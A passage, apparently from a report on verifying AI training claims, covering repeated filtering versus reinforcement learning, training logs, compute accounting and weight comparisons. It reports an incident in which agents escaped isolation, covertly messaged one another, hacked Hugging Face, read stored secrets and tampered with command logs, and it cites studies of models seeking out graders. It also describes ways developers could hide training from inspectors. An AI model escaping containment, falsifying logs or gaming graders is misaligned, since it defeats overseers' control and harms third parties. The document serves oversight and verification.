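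In the earlier example of 16 attempts with 4 right answers, each right answer now has a factor of 1 and each wrong one a factor of 0. Restoring the baseline of 0.25 returns the wrong answers to the sum with factors of −0.25, but doesn't change the average direction over many attempts. Failed attempts also stay in the sum if a failure earns −1 instead of 0 and there is no baseline, and training then makes them less likely.

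The two updates match only while the attempts come from the current model. After one update, the stored attempts no longer show what the model would do. The more often a developer generates new attempts, filters them and fine-tunes again, the closer the process comes to reinforcement learning. *STaR* (2022) applied such a cycle to reasoning problems and described it as an approximation to a policy gradient.

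Experiments on single-turn problems give a rough idea of how closely filtering approximates reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on mathematics, generating new attempts throughout training. Its average score rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with filtering and to 56.3% with GRPO. Filtering reached 56.1% once they corrected for stale attempts and limited the size of each update, as PPO does.

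*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found that filtering once worked much less well than GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts and answer checker for both methods. The starting model scored 67.3%. One round of filtering gave 66.9% and three rounds gave 70.1%, while GRPO, which refreshed its attempts 300 times, reached 77.8%. Neither experiment involved tools, so the gap could be larger or smaller for agents.

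A developer's name for the method isn't enough to show how a model was trained. Xiong and colleagues call repeated filtering arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, while *Deep Research* lists it under supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues use "rejection sampling fine-tuning" to mean training a model to imitate Claude's successes, while Chaudhry uses it to mean training a model on its own successes.

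A declared recipe should therefore state which model generated the attempts, whether the developer selected them by score and how many times it repeated the process. A rule against agentic reinforcement learning should cover repeated filtering of a model's own multi-step attempts. Otherwise, the invented developer could replace its hidden fourth stage with ten rounds of filtering and truthfully declare them as supervised fine-tuning.

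Some developers mix the methods. GLM-4.5's developer trained an agent by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a model on its outputs, and then resumed reinforcement learning on the improved model. The developer later trained a single model to imitate several specialists, as DeepSeek did.

### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Raoof and colleagues made the most direct comparison on agent tasks, using Qwen3-8B. The software scores below come from a sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified issues. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

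| Training | SWE-bench Verified sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Imitation only | 23.7% | 6.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 13.5% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed, probably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn much. Imitation gave it enough skill to earn some rewards. An inspector who finds a modest set of trajectories in a developer's fine-tuning data should therefore ask whether the developer used them to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

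The reinforcement learning stage used short programming problems, but it improved the model's ability to repair real software. The reference solutions were about 20 lines long, and none of the problems required the model to search a large project or edit several files. A rule that exempted environments because their tasks looked simple would have allowed this training.

More imitation training can make up for some of the missing reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues trained another version of the 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 trajectories without reinforcement learning. It averaged 27.4% across the seven tests, against 27.9% for the model trained on 10,000 trajectories and then with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 tasks. On the full SWE-bench Verified, the imitation-only model scored higher, 38.9% against 31.9%.

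Reinforcement learning may also change how an agent works. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-4B in the same situations before and after training on multi-turn tasks and scored its next action. The trained model chose a better action than the original in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, it chose better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake situations. After these mistakes, it finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% before training.

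The advantage appeared mainly late in an attempt and shrank when the limit on turns was tight. Recovery from errors may be the skill that matters most to a regulator worried about agents that work for long periods without supervision. Imitation might teach this skill less well, since a teacher's trajectories contain the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's. But Zhu and colleagues didn't include an imitation-trained model, so their results don't show whether more trajectories would have had the same effect.

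### Copying a rival's agent

A developer without a good teacher model can query another company's model through its public interface and train on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Liu (2026) wrote in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that CNN had asked all three for comment, but the article included no reply. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to a US House committee. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to that accusation when Liu wrote.

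In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

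Tian's first point is true but doesn't address the charge about fake accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, for instance when a company makes a cheaper version of its own model, according to Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*. Elon Musk responded to the February accusations by accusing Anthropic of stealing training data, which has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies copied Claude. The figures still deserve independent checking, because they come from a competitor that also cites them to support chip export controls.

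If the figures are right, the volume would be more than enough to train an agent. If each step counts as one exchange, Yang and colleagues' 17,906 attempts took at most 1.3 million exchanges, including failed attempts. The June figure is more than twenty times as large. Some of the exchanges may not have been part of agent tasks, and an exchange with Claude doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on it.

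Account records at the company that runs the copied model could help an inspector, because the accused developer can't delete them. They are more likely to reveal a large campaign than a small one. At Yang and colleagues' success rate, collecting 500 successful trajectories would take roughly 100,000 exchanges, and an ordinary business customer might have that many too.

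## Logs, job records and checkpoint histories

Engineers log training runs to diagnose problems, and an inspector can use the same logs to look for stages the developer didn't declare. With them, the inspector can tell reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning fairly well, and can sometimes identify multi-step training if the developer recorded the turns. The logs are much weaker evidence that no stage is missing, because the developer controls most of them. An inspector therefore learns most by comparing records from different programs, teams or companies.

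### The records of a large run

A large run normally produces at least seven kinds of record:

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker: curves and settings for each run | The training program | Members of the project | Until someone deletes it |
| Scheduler entries: which job used which chips, and when | The cluster's scheduling software | Cluster administrators | Months or years |
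| Container starts | The container platform | Platform administrators | Hours to months |
| Code commits | Engineers | Anyone allowed to rewrite the project's history | The life of the project |
| Storage writes | The storage service, if someone has switched logging on | Storage administrators | Weeks or months |
| Checkpoints and their save times | The training program | Anyone who can write to the folder | Often only the latest few |
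| Incident notes | Engineers on call | Their authors and managers | Years |

These lifetimes are rough, and each company sets its own. Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, deletes its events after only an hour unless an administrator changes the setting. Developers delete checkpoints because they are large. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the invented developer's model takes 200 gigabytes, which gives the developer a plausible reason to keep only a few. Without retention rules like those in drug manufacturing and auditing, an inspector who finds a gap can't tell whether the developer was hiding something or saving money.

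At least one large developer keeps many of its old rollouts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. For its technical report on the incident, OpenAI went back through millions of rollouts from past training and evaluation runs. It plotted how often a model had probed systems outside its task during part of a training run, and found that the rate had risen. An inspector could ask for a similar plot of tool calls per attempt, even if nobody had counted them during the run.

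### What reinforcement learning looks like in a log

Reinforcement learning adds several curves to the loss curve that supervised fine-tuning produces, because the model generates the material it learns from and engineers want to monitor it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a typical set in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a proof in Lean, send it to a proof checker, read the errors and revise. Their six curves show the reward, the response length, the share of problems on which the model used the checker, the share it solved on every attempt, the test score and the entropy.

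Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Many developers also log the drift $D$ from a reference model, usually a copy of the weights from before reinforcement learning:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v}\pi_{\theta}(v\mid h_t)\log \pi_{\theta}(v\mid h_t), \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

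Here $h_t$ is the text before the $t$-th token, $v$ runs over every token that could come next, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. $H_t$ is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one token, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. The drift is 0 when the model and the reference are identical, and it grows as training makes some responses more probable than they were.

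The shapes of these curves vary too much to identify reinforcement learning. In Ji and colleagues' run, responses grew slightly longer and entropy fell slowly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed around step 30 and a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

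The fact that the developer logged these quantities at all is more informative. A share of problems "solved on every attempt" makes sense only if the program attempts each problem several times and scores the results. Repeated filtering of a model's own attempts, which is close to reinforcement learning, would also produce this figure. A missing curve is less informative, because a program that doesn't penalise drift, for example, may never calculate it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) set the drift penalty to zero in one run.

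### Separating multi-step from single-turn runs

Tan's thesis reports a single-turn run and a multi-turn run on similar programming tasks in Dafny, a language in which software can prove that a program meets its specification. Comparing the runs can show which log entries differ, but it can't isolate the effect of the extra turns because the multi-turn run also used a larger model, different training software and a different reward.

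The total number of calls to the checker is a poor guide to whether a run was agentic. The single-turn run made roughly 200,000 calls because the checker scored every answer, and an inspector might mistake these in a log for an agent's tool calls. The number of calls per attempt is somewhat more useful, but a scoring program may also call the checker more than once per attempt, for instance to compile an answer and then verify it.

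The order of events is much better evidence. In Tan's single-turn run, the first check ended the attempt, but in the multi-turn run the model could try again after a failed check, up to four tries in total. The multi-turn log therefore includes a curve for the average number of turns per attempt, which would not be useful for a single-turn run. On validation problems, this average fell from about 3.86 to 3.14 as the model began to succeed earlier.

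Prompt length is a second clue. In single-turn training, the task list fixes the prompts, so their average length shouldn't drift as the model improves. In Tan's multi-turn run, prompts grew moderately longer as later ones included failed programs and error messages, while the model's output fell from about 220 tokens per turn to under 130.

A developer could obscure this by storing each turn as a separate example. Tan's retry prompts contain only the original problem, the latest failed program and its errors, so a file of them would look like unrelated single-turn tasks about fixing code. To catch this, an inspector would search the prompts for text the model had written earlier in the run.

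Ji and colleagues' checker-use rate has a different weakness. It measures the share of problems on which the model used the checker, so it would be the same whether the model checked its work once or thirty times on each problem. The rate is still clear evidence of training with a tool, because it rose until the model used the checker on almost every problem.

Even a complete log of turns doesn't show what the model learned from them. Tan examined 800 training attempts, of which 256 ended in a verified program, but only 14 of those succeeded after an earlier failure. In more than half of the attempts that began with a failure, the model then submitted empty or nearly empty changes. The training was clearly multi-step, but it mostly made the model better at writing a correct program on the first try.

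### Generation jobs and update jobs

If the tracker is missing, the pattern of computing may still point to reinforcement learning. In the simplest design, the chips generate a batch of attempts, update the weights, and copy the new weights to the servers that generate the next batch. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cycle. Some systems generate attempts and update weights at the same time, which hides the alternation in the chips' activity, but they must still send new weights to the generating servers.

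Those transfers also help distinguish training from evaluation. A large evaluation starts thousands of containers, as agentic training does, but doesn't change the model's weights. If the invented developer updated its model after every 3,200 attempts in the hidden fourth stage, the 3.2 million attempts would require 1,000 updates. Each copy of the model that generates attempts would receive 200 gigabytes per update, or 200 terabytes over the whole stage, which would be hard to explain as an evaluation.

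The traffic could be far smaller if the developer used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), as Tan did in the multi-turn run. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so the developer would have to send only the added weights after each update.

### Comparing one record with another

If the invented developer deletes the tracker entry for its fourth stage, the scheduler will still have a record of the chips used, the storage service may have logged the checkpoints, and the network equipment may have counted the traffic. The developer would need help from several teams, and perhaps a cloud provider, to remove every trace. Checking whether the declared stages account for all the chip time requires a separate calculation.

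Save times and scheduler entries must agree, for example. Suppose the developer declares that single-turn reinforcement learning was the last stage, and the scheduler's entry for that job ends on 20 March, but the file with the released weights dates from 29 March. The developer may have copied the file, in which case its cryptographic fingerprint will match that of the last checkpoint from the declared job. If the fingerprints differ, something changed the weights during those nine days. Converting the weights to a more compact format would explain the difference, and the inspector can check this by repeating the conversion. If that doesn't reproduce the released file, the developer has to identify the job that produced it.

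This comparison is reliable only to the extent that different people control the two records. One administrator with access to both the scheduler and the storage could change the dates in both so that they still match. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Nothing in that account suggests that the agents altered the tool's records, but a monitoring system on the same network isn't necessarily independent.

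Records held by another company are harder to falsify. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took over five days. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. An inspector looking for undeclared agentic training could similarly use records from a cloud provider or from any service that the agents contacted during training.

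### How long OpenAI took to learn what its agents had done

The incident is also a test of whether a developer knows what is in its own records. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they used an internal software store to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI gives the following dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to the store |
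| Around 26 May | An internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation run; they decide it needn't stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads to the discovery that someone has taken administrator control of the store |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
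| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |

That was 91 days after the first file and 55 days after a team inside the company had seen the behaviour. OpenAI made the connection by comparing findings with the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

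The delay came more from people not putting the records together than from missing records. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Some of the later reconstruction probably depended on staff's decision on 5 July to take the store offline and preserve its contents before rebuilding it.

A developer can declare a recipe in good faith and still get it wrong. OpenAI had meant to block internet access in some of its training tasks, but agents found a way around the restriction, and the model mainly responsible for the attack trained during that period. If OpenAI had declared in June that those tasks gave the model no internet access, it would have been mistaken. An inspector who read the environment's code would have reached the same wrong conclusion, and only the logs could have corrected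 it.

### What outside investigators could reconstruct

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of the July evaluation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work.

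To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, though with a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Some of the missing activity had been lost when containers reset, and some transcripts seemed to have been cut off early.

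OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. It ran a broader search, which returned 1,196, only after the investigators reported gaps. Without a way to measure what was missing, the investigators might have thought the first set covered most of what happened.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them with the time and computing available, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. An inspector can't match a transcript with a scheduler or network record unless both have reliable times.

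More unusually, some agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had interfered with the software that executed its commands, so the transcript listed one command while the machine ran another. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts, or OpenAI counts only changes made to a log after the software wrote it. Either way, an inspector would want commands recorded outside the machine that the agent can reach.

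Nobody could read all of this by hand, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, one pass through the 320 billion tokens of the invented fourth stage would take about 13 hours. Reliability is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed, since one AI reader overlooked a large amount of data and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

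OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for more in future cases, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and classifiers that search the training data for similar behaviour.

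An inspector could adapt the message test to look for undeclared training by drawing 100 container starts at random from the platform's log and asking the developer for the transcript behind each. If a tenth of the containers belonged to an undeclared training stage, the chance of missing it in all 100 draws would be about 1 in 38,000. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 37%, and the inspector would need a larger sample. The log would need tamper-evident commitments so that the developer could not remove entries before the draw without detection.

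## Checking a declared recipe against the computing it would need

An undeclared stage of training still occupies chips, whatever the developer does to the logs. In compute accounting, an inspector adds up the computing that the declared stages should have needed, compares it with what the developer's chips could have done, and asks the developer to explain the difference. This would probably expose a hidden stage as large as pre-training, but is much less likely to expose the invented developer's fourth stage, which used less computing than the usual error in such estimates.

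The method is appealing because it can support a negative claim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it never trained a model above some limit. It could do so by having every job in its data centres verified and showing that the jobs add up to the centres' full capacity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar argument, that a data centre has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. Both arguments are meant for large training runs, whereas verifying a ban on agentic reinforcement learning needs a much more detailed account of the computing used.

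### What each stage should cost

A model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and costs about twice as much again. This gives two rules of thumb:

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6PD, \qquad C_{\text{generation}} \approx 2PD$$

$P$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning involves both generating attempts and training on them, which together take 8 operations per parameter per token if the developer trains once on every attempt. An attempt that the developer throws away takes only the 2 operations per parameter per token needed to generate it.

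To turn operations into chip time, the inspector needs to know how fast the chips worked:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{3600 \, H \, U}$$

Here $H$ is the chip's peak speed in operations per second and $U$ is its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives an Nvidia H100's peak as about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the usual precision, and typical utilisation in training as 20% to 60%. Generation is usually less efficient, because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token and spends much of its time waiting for them.

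### The invented developer's accounts

The table assumes H100 chips, a utilisation of 40% for training and 10% for generation, and 2,000 tokens per fine-tuning example.

| Stage | Generation (operations) | Training (operations) | Total (operations) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 4,167,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 800 |
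| Single-turn reinforcement learning | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 124,000 |
| **All declared stages** | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 4,292,000 |
| Undeclared agentic stage | $6.4 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 311,000 |

The undeclared stage comes to about 4% of the declared operations. If the inspector accepts differences of up to 5%, the developer passes.

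The omission rises to about 7% when measured in chip-hours, and the developer fails the check. Generation accounts for only a quarter of the hidden stage's operations but 57% of its chip-hours, because it uses the chips inefficiently. An inspector looking for agentic training should therefore count chip-hours as well as operations.

However, the chip-hour figure depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Suppose the developer declared 40% utilisation for pre-training, but the chips actually ran at 43.2%. Pre-training would have taken about 311,000 fewer chip-hours than the inspector calculates, which is enough to cover the whole hidden stage. The inspector would have to measure utilisation to within a couple of percentage points to notice.

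### What the estimate leaves out

The rules of thumb ignore most of the cost of attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the tokens before it. In a standard dense model, each layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. Processing a token therefore takes about $24d^2$ operations per layer. Attention adds about $4d$ operations for every earlier token. In a text of $n$ tokens, there are on average $n/2$ earlier tokens, so the extra cost as a fraction of the basic cost is

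$$\frac{4d \cdot n/2}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{12d}$$

If $d$ is 10,000, this adds 3% to the computing needed for a 4,000-token answer but 83% to that needed for a 100,000-token agentic attempt. If we count attention in every stage and assume pre-training passages of 8,000 tokens, the omission grows to about 7% of the declared operations and 12% of the declared chip-hours. The increase would be smaller for a model whose design limits how many earlier tokens each new token can attend to.

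Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6%. They recommend the simple formula in most cases, but not for training mainly on sequences longer than about 100,000 tokens. Agentic reinforcement learning may well fall into that exception.

Waiting for tools also makes a hidden stage more visible, since chips reserved for an agent may sit idle while its tests run. Careless engineering has the same effect because it adds computation. A model normally stores its intermediate results between turns. If it instead reprocessed the whole history after each of 60 tool calls, generation in the hidden stage would take about $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly a third as many as pre-training. A developer trying to hide the stage would presumably avoid such waste.

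A developer could use failed runs to explain some of the computing used by a hidden stage. If crashes and restarts wasted 5% of pre-training time, they would account for 208,000 chip-hours, or two thirds of what the hidden stage used. The developer could claim such losses even if they never happened, so the inspector would have to check the claim against the incident notes and the scheduler's records.

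### How much computing reinforcement learning uses

Few developers publish how they divide computing among stages. The available figures range from a tiny fraction of pre-training to about the same amount.

| Model | Stage | Compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 405B | Preference training | About 0.001% | Erben and colleagues' estimate from a published recipe |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Supervised fine-tuning | About 1% | Erben and colleagues' estimate, with a guessed batch size |
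| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | More than 10% | DeepSeek's technical report |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning for reasoning | About 25% (a split of 20 to 80) | A single data point that Erben and colleagues cite with caution |
| Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning | About 100% | A newsletter report that Ord cites |

The last figure comes from *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which estimates that xAI used roughly $10^{26}$ operations to post-train Grok 4. None of the figures separates agentic from single-turn training.

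By these standards, the invented developer uses little compute for reinforcement learning. Its two stages together used about 6% as much as pre-training. If its hidden stage had used as much as pre-training, it would have taken about 7 million chip-hours at the same utilisation, and even a rough account would have left a large amount of compute unexplained. Compute accounting therefore becomes more useful as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

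A small stage can still matter. Erben and colleagues point out that the extra computing for DeepSeek-R1 improved its reasoning out of proportion to the amount used. Ord thinks Grok 4 gained little from using much more, perhaps because reinforcement learning uses computing so inefficiently. An inspector therefore can't learn much about an agent's capability from the size of the stage alone.

Generation's share of the operations in reinforcement learning depends on the method. It is 25% if the developer trains once on every attempt, and 57% if the developer keeps only one attempt in four, as in some kinds of filtering. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations to choose each move by searching ahead and only about $10^{11}$ to train on the result, so more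 than 99% of the computing went into generation. Language models don't usually search this way, but generation's share could also rise if a developer had its model explore many branches of a task.

### Other work on the same chips

Even an accurately measured difference between declared and available computing is hard to interpret, because generating rollouts is the same operation as answering customers. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. On the chips, those runs would have looked much like ordinary use of o1. Separating rollouts from customer use is even harder when they share a chip because, according to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't measure utilisation for each process separately.

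Suppose the invented developer's chat service generates 5 billion tokens a day. Overstating this traffic by 18% for a year would account for all 320 billion tokens of hidden rollouts. Billing records would reveal the overstatement if customers paid by the token, but free users aren't billed. The developer would then have to explain only the weight updates, perhaps as a failed experiment.

An inspector can't settle the matter with the total that the developer reports under EU law, because that total leaves out much of what the chips do. The European Commission's guidelines define the computing that counts toward the threshold for systemic risk:

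| Activity | Does it count? | How it could conceal agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer discards | The developer could describe rollouts as synthetic data |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No | Tests may use the same environments |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No | The developer could describe a training run as an experiment |
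| Training a parent model for distillation | No | The agentic training could take place in the parent |
| Training a separate reward model | No | The developer could overstate its cost |

These exclusions make some sense for a total meant to track a model's capabilities, but the exclusion for parent models leaves a large gap. The invented developer could run its fourth stage on a copy of the model, have the copy produce 100,000 trajectories of 100,000 tokens each, and train the released model on them. Generating the trajectories and training on them would add $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations to the reported total, about 0.1%. The $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations used to train the copy to act as an agent would not count. To find them, an inspector needs a list of everything the chips did, whether or not it counts toward the legal total.

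### Measuring what the chips did

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to compare the computing declared with the computing done, using sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters. All three also require a way to verify the declared jobs.

The simplest check is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. This assumption prevents a developer from gaining spare time by understating its utilisation, but it can raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50% utilisation in training. If an inspector assumed 50% and an honest developer had reached only 40%, about 833,000 chip-hours of pre-training would look unexplained, almost three times as many as the hidden stage takes. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate for each kind of job, or helping the developer to run its chips more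 efficiently.

An inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the relationship is complicated because it depends on the kind of calculation, the temperature and even the wear on the chip. Training programs also often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recalculate them during the backward pass. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, training takes 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more than the formula predicts. The inspector has to allow for this repetition without letting the developer claim more of it than took place.

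The last approach compares the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. This could distinguish training from generation even when both use the same number of chip-hours, but whether it could distinguish generating rollouts from serving customers is less clear. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also finish a job in fewer hours while keeping its pattern, and use the saved time for something else. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to cheat could probably defeat classification by power use, though temporary access to the code might make such classification feasible.

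### How large the errors are

Published error margins give a sense of what an account could miss. The last column applies each percentage to the invented developer's declared operations.

| Source of error | Published size | Compared with the hidden stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between estimates from hardware and from parameters | A factor of 1.4 on average | 9.5 times as large |
| Margin that the European Commission accepts | 30% | 7 times as large |
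| Gap that remains after averaging the two estimates | About 18% | 4 times as large |
| Ignoring long texts (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 6% | 1.4 times as large |
| Changes in speed with the time of day (Llama 3) | 1% to 2% | A quarter to a half as large |

The factor of 1.4 is an average over 23 models for which Erben and colleagues had both kinds of estimate. The gap varies a good deal between models, and they cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of 2. An inspector on site, with complete job records and measured utilisation, should get considerably more accurate estimates than researchers working from published figures. But even the 6% error from ignoring long texts is larger than the hidden stage's share of the computing.

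The legal tolerances are wide because they are meant for a threshold that sorts models by powers of ten. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the training computing, unless the authority asks about them. They would treat two estimates as implausibly far apart only if they differed by more than a factor of 10. These tolerances are reasonable for that threshold, but under a ban on one kind of training they would exempt most of the stages that an inspector is looking for, including the invented developer's.

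The period the accounts cover also matters. If the invented developer has 4,000 chips, they provide about 35 million chip-hours a year, and the hidden stage uses 0.9% of them. An inspector who could explain 99% of the year's chip time could still miss the whole stage. If the stage ran on all 4,000 chips at once, it would take about 78 hours, or 46% of one week's capacity. Weekly accounts would make a gap of that size obvious, unless the developer disguised the stage as other work.

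The developer could respond by running the stage slowly. About 36 chips could complete it in a year, using less than 1% of the cluster in any week, but the agent would be ready a year late. The developer could also rent chips that the inspector doesn't know about, and the accounts for the cluster's 4,000 chips would still balance.

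## What model weights reveal about how a model was trained

If a developer trains a model on chips an inspector doesn't know about, the released weights may still contain traces of that training. By comparing the released model with the model it started from, an inspector can often tell whether the training text was close to the model's own output, as in reinforcement learning, or came from elsewhere. This doesn't show whether the training was agentic. No published study appears to distinguish multi-step from single-turn reinforcement learning by weights alone, and the one comparison that includes agents found the same pattern in both.

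| Access | What the inspector can compare | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | Its behaviour and internal activity with those of other models | Habits picked up in training |
| Final model and its base | Weights and outputs before and after | Whether the model learned from text like its own |
| Series of checkpoints | The change at each stage | Undeclared steps, and habits that grow during training |

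### The final model alone

A single set of weights contains no record of its earlier values. An inspector can test whether the model works well as an agent, but good performance doesn't prove that the developer used reinforcement learning, because imitation can also produce a capable agent. Habits that make sense only in a training environment may be better clues.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through reinforcement learning. Two of these versions reasoned about how a grader would score them in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out such behaviour. On some tests, up to a third of attempts included a search for the grading program. A model that searches folders for a grading script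 has probably learned from tasks that had one, or has imitated a model that did.

Activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, can contain similar clues. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic could run the monitor on its own training episodes, but an outside inspector with only the final model would have to guess what those episodes looked like.

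### Subtracting the base model

If the developer also provides the base model, from before the training in question, the inspector can compare the two models weight by weight. The simplest measure is the share of weights that stayed the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, calculated this share for publicly released models. After reinforcement learning or preference training, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

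This looks like a test for reinforcement learning, but further comparisons in the same paper suggest that the training text matters more than the method:

| Method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unlike the model's own output | 6.8% |
| Preference training without earlier fine-tuning on similar text | Unlike the model's own output | 6.8% and 7.7% |
| Preference training after such fine-tuning | Similar to the model's output | 81.4% |
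| Fine-tuning on filtered attempts | The model's own output | 91.2% |
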